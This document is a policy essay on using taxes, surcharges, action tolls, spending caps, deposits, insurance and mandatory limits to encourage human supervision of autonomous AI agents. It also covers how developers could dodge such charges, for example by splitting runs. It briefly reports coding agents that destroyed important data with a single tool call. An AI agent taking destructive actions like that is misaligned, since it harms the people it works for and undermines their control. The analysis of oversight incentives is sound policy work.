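Slesinsky proposed a small tax on every API call, similar to a Tobin tax on currency trades, to discourage people from running models in a loop. His reason was that a person using a chatbot can take as long as they like to think about each reply and can stop if they dislike it. He thought the tax was unnecessary in 2023, when a call to GPT-4 cost several cents, but worried about what would happen as costs fell. On GPT-6 Luna, a turn of the example run now costs about a sixth of a cent.

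A tax of one cent per call would add $1 to the example run. That is 22% of the bill on Opus 5.5, but it would make the run on Luna nearly seven times as expensive. A paralegal who asked 100 questions and read every answer would also pay $1 in tax. Developers could halve the tax by having the agent make two tool calls per turn, but this would weaken oversight somewhat.

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a flat tax per call would push people towards longer calls and more powerful models. He preferred taxing training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size. Slesinsky also suggested a minimum response time, to stop models from reacting to each other faster than people can follow. Mowshowitz objected that this too would favour larger models, which are slower anyway.

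A surcharge aimed more directly at supervision could rise with the number of turns since a person last made a decision. Suppose each turn costs an extra 0.1 cents for every turn since the last approval, so the tenth turn without one costs an extra cent and the hundredth an extra ten cents. The surcharge on the 100-turn example run would be $5.05 if it ran unattended and 55 cents if a person gave approval after every tenth turn.

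The $4.50 difference covers only a quarter of the reviewer's time. To make the supervised run as cheap as the unattended one, the provider would have to quadruple the surcharge, which would raise the price of the unattended run from $4.48 to $24.68. Few developers would pay that if another company sold a similar model without the surcharge.

Developers could also reduce the surcharge by splitting the job. Ten unattended runs of ten turns would incur the same surcharge as a single run with nine approvals. If the handover notes fitted into the usual 20,000-token opening, splitting would also cut the input bill from $3.48 to $2.54. The provider could instead count turns across an account, but a company that starts a thousand unrelated jobs a day would then be charged as if those jobs were one long run.

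Charging for what an agent does is a better response to splitting. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a toll on each action with outside effects, such as a refund, a payment or a change to a database. A program allows the action only if the toll fits within the remaining budget for losses. Otherwise it chooses a safer action, passes the decision on or records that it couldn't proceed. If all agents share a budget, ten short runs that issue one refund each incur the same tolls as one long run that issues all ten. The model provider often can't see which tool calls are dangerous, so the company that runs the harness would usually have to collect the toll.

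Default spending caps would be much easier to introduce. OpenAI and GitHub already offer optional caps, but a provider could cap every unattended run unless the developer chose otherwise. A $5 cap on Opus 5.5 would let the 100-turn example run finish but stop a longer run of the same kind after about 108 turns. Many developers would probably keep the default, as most Claude Code users did with the effort level. The cap would stop agents stuck in loops, but like Copilot's caps, it wouldn't prevent an agent from doing damage before it reached the spending limit.

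### Deposits and insurance

Another possibility is to require a deposit that the developer loses if an agent causes harm. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up $1,000 for a month costs about $4, roughly the price of one example run. For a developer who makes a thousand runs that month, this is less than half a cent per run. Deposits would cost careful developers little, but somebody would have to decide who was at fault. A provider that kept the money would have a conflict of interest, and some mistakes are discovered only after the developer has got the deposit back.

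Insurance can cover larger losses than most deposits can. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's risk from records of what it does. Before the agent is deployed, the insurer would estimate the expected loss on a particular task for a particular customer, and require human review only where that loss justifies the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $5. A $2 review that catches half of such mistakes saves $2.50 on average, which is more than it costs. If it catches only 13.6% of them, it saves 68 cents and isn't worth paying for. The token price of the command doesn't affect whether the review is worthwhile.

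The result also depends on who bears the loss. If the company would pay only a fifth of the $50,000, and its customers the rest, the careful review saves the company 50 cents and it will skip the review. Catalini and colleagues express this as a condition on how much effort *v* each company puts into checking:

*κ*′(*v*) = *ϑ* × (1 − *τ*) × *L* × *∂s*/*∂V*

The left side is the cost of a little more checking. On the right, *ϑ* is the fraction of the social loss that the company bears, 1 − *τ* measures how badly the agents depart from what people want, and *L* is the amount of work they do. The last term is how much *s*, the verified share of that work, rises as *V*, the total effort of all companies, increases. A planner who cared about everyone would set *ϑ* to 1. Companies with a lower *ϑ* check too little, and if *ϑ* is zero they have no reason to check at all.

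Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise *ϑ*. Catalini and colleagues also suggest that sellers of agents charge for each use of the model, plus a surcharge that rises with how hard the work is to verify. They criticise flat fees because each extra task adds to the seller's risk but not to its revenue. An insurer could offer a lower premium for good supervision and, unlike a token provider, would lose money if the supervision turned out to be fake.

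Insurers need records of past losses to set fair premiums, and agents change faster than those records accumulate. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies that can watch agents work to have an advantage over traditional insurers. Insurance also works less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer, because the victims would then bear most of the loss.

### Taxing tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a government surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell. They want to replace tax revenue that would be lost if AI took over people's jobs, and do not claim that the tax would make agents safer. A 10% tax would add 45 cents to the example run. But the proposal would exempt sales to businesses that use the tokens to produce something else, and this exemption would cover many of the agents that run unattended.

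Without that exemption, the tax would also fall on oversight. Having a separate Opus 5.5 reviewer reread the run after every turn would add 35 cents in tax, while using a human reviewer would add none. A token tax meant to encourage supervision would therefore have to exempt reviewing models, and tax inspectors would have to distinguish reviews from other requests.

Other proposals have different aims. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) looks for ways to reduce waste in AI use, and credits Korinek and Lockwood with proposing a token tax earlier to raise revenue and encourage efficiency. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence*, suggests tax incentives to limit false outputs and copyright infringement. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, address safety more directly, listing catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others.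 They warn that the probability and size of this risk are speculative, and that companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before.

### When a limit works better than a price

The case for taxing harm goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who observed in *The Economics of Welfare* that businesses care about their private returns, which can differ from the returns to society. His remedy, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017), was to tax activities that harm others and pay "bounties" for those that benefit them. If the tax equals the harm, the business takes the full harm into account and can decide for itself how to respond.

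Suppose nine reviews cost $18 and halve the harm that the example run is expected to do to outsiders. If the developer were taxed an amount equal to the expected harm, they would pay for the reviews only if the harm without them were more than $36 a run. If it were $5, the developer would pay the tax and run the agent without reviews. Pigou's reasoning supports this result, because $18 of reviewing would prevent only $2.50 of harm. A good tax would therefore encourage developers to supervise agents doing dangerous work, while most other agents would run unattended.

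A regulator could instead require a minimum amount of checking. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out in 1974 when such a rule beats a price. The regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs companies to comply. With a price, it can't be sure how much checking they will do, and with a minimum, it can't be sure how much they will spend. The advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = *σ*² × (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

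*C*″ is how quickly the cost of an extra check rises as companies do more of them. *B*″, which is negative, is how quickly the benefit of an extra check falls. *σ*² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. The price is the better choice when Δ is positive, and the minimum is better when Δ is negative.

For an agent that sometimes refunds the wrong customer $20, each unchecked refund does about as much harm as the last, so the benefit of another check hardly changes. If *C*″ is 1 and *B*″ is −0.2, Δ is 0.4*σ*² and a price works better. If the benefit changes sharply around some level of checking, *B*″ might be −3. With *C*″ still at 1, Δ is then −*σ*², and the minimum works better. Weitzman's example of such a case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price might bring disastrously few.

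A harm can be rare and severe without having such a threshold. If each unattended run has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, doubling the number of runs roughly doubles the risk. In theory, a price works well in that case. But agents that use the same model may all make the same mistake at once, and a malicious user may need only one agent that nobody checks. Against such a user, cutting the number of unchecked agents from 1,000 to 500 hardly helps, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last one.

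A comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI development, similarly argues that the first company to train a more powerful model creates much of the risk and later ones add less, whereas a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one. Weitzman's formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before. He notes that without such assumptions, there may be no price that produces the desired amount. A regulator would then do better to ban an action or require approval for it every time.

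In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) reply that Weitzman's case for limits depends on a fixed tax rate. A government could instead publish a rate that rises with the harm, much as income tax rates rise with income. They show that a tax equal to the expected harm works better than a limit even when the government is unsure how large the harm will be, because companies still use what they know about their own costs. They also point out that a strict limit is equivalent to a tax of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive tax beyond it.

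That reply supports a rising charge, but the government still has to estimate the expected harm. For a disaster that would cost $1 billion, the right tax is $100 a run if the chance per run is one in 10 million, and $1 if it is one in a billion. Nobody can currently tell which of those chances applies to an ordinary agent. A $1 tax would change very little, while a $100 tax would end most unattended runs, including harmless ones.

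Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a Pigouvian tax doesn't lead to the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each one believes. They recommend that the regulator decide whether a system needs a restricted trial before release, then use the results to release or withdraw it. For agents, this could mean a period in which a human approves every action before any unattended use is allowed. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that economists at MIT also found taxes ineffective in theory, and suggested combining them with rules that keep the technology out of high-risk sectors at first.

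Limits also have a practical advantage when they are easier to check. Weitzman gives the example of a mine, where an inspector can't easily measure the pollution seeping out but can easily see whether the right equipment is installed. An inspector could likewise confirm that an agent can't send a payment without approval, but would struggle to measure the danger of each run. For the most severe harms, this favours conditions such as vetting and compulsory approval. Prices seem better suited to frequent, moderate and measurable losses.

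### Tokens as a measure of danger

Tokens measure computation, so a charge based on them doesn't reflect how dangerous an agent's actions are. David Friedman, as summarised by The AI Daily Brief, objected to a token tax proposed by the investor Mark Cuban because a million tokens could produce spam or valuable legal analysis, and because the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens aren't a standard unit and would set separate rates for different families of models. That would make the tax fairer, but it still wouldn't measure danger. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* describes coding agents that destroyed important data with a single tool call.

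*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the best defence of crude measures. It accepts that computing power and cost can be poor guides to risk, but argues that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well. They also do little harm when crossing a threshold only means registering with the government. By the same reasoning, heavy token use could trigger a requirement to keep logs or name a responsible person. If this requirement were applied by mistake, the developer would only have some extra paperwork, whereas a surcharge could make a useful agent unaffordable.

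It is unclear whether computing should be taxed or subsidised. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that it may deserve a subsidy under Pigou's rule, partly because companies learn from one another's training. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between developers and finds that, when safety measures greatly reduce performance, subsidies that help weaker competitors catch up can encourage all developers to neglect safety. Subsidising review would be safer than subsidising computing in general, because developers would get nothing extra for running more agents without review.

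### Customers who go elsewhere

Developers who dislike a surcharge can move to an open model, which costs about a fifth as much as a closed one. If they run it on their own computers, no provider sees or screens their requests, so a surcharge could reduce oversight. Mowshowitz made this objection to Slesinsky's tax and added that other countries could sell untaxed access.

Discounts largely avoid this problem, because free caches during approvals give customers no reason to leave a provider. For taxes, Irwin and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computers could check how many tokens a model produces and report the tax, which would cover open models on rented machines. They list models that people host themselves as an unsolved problem, but many companies would rather rent than buy and maintain enough chips to run a large model.

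A provider that introduces a surcharge alone will also lose customers to other closed models. Providers can't simply agree on one, because competition law in the US and the EU generally forbids rivals from fixing prices. An agreed discount would have the same problem.

The companies could more safely agree on a technical standard for what counts as a supervised run, including the format of its logs, and let each company choose its own price. Lawyers would still need to check that the standard didn't shut out smaller rivals. A government could also impose the charge on everyone. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax measures with a simple majority, while many other kinds of regulation need more votes to overcome a filibuster.

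A provider acting alone might even profit from safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which businesses that build on an AI system bear some of the cost of its failures, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition between these businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. This suggests that a provider could sell good approval tools as a feature. But customers will pay only to avoid their own losses, not to prevent harm to others.

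### Small sums

Token prices are low compared with wages, so no realistic discount will pay for an engineer to watch an agent all day. But a provider could make automated review free and remove the charge for a slow answer, and on the example run it would give up less than $1.50 at list prices. Even a tax too small to change any developer's behaviour could raise money for inspectors. Faivre and Cen list funding for AI oversight as one of the three main reasons to tax AI.

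Prices have much less effect on a malicious user. The example run costs $17.13 on GPT-6 Astra and would cost $34.26 on GPT-6 Cyber. Someone expecting to steal $100,000 wouldn't be deterred by another $17, and might be paying with a stolen card. A charge high enough to deter them would also drive away hospitals and small companies trying to protect their own systems. OpenAI's vetting is a better barrier because it depends on who the customer is and what they intend to do.
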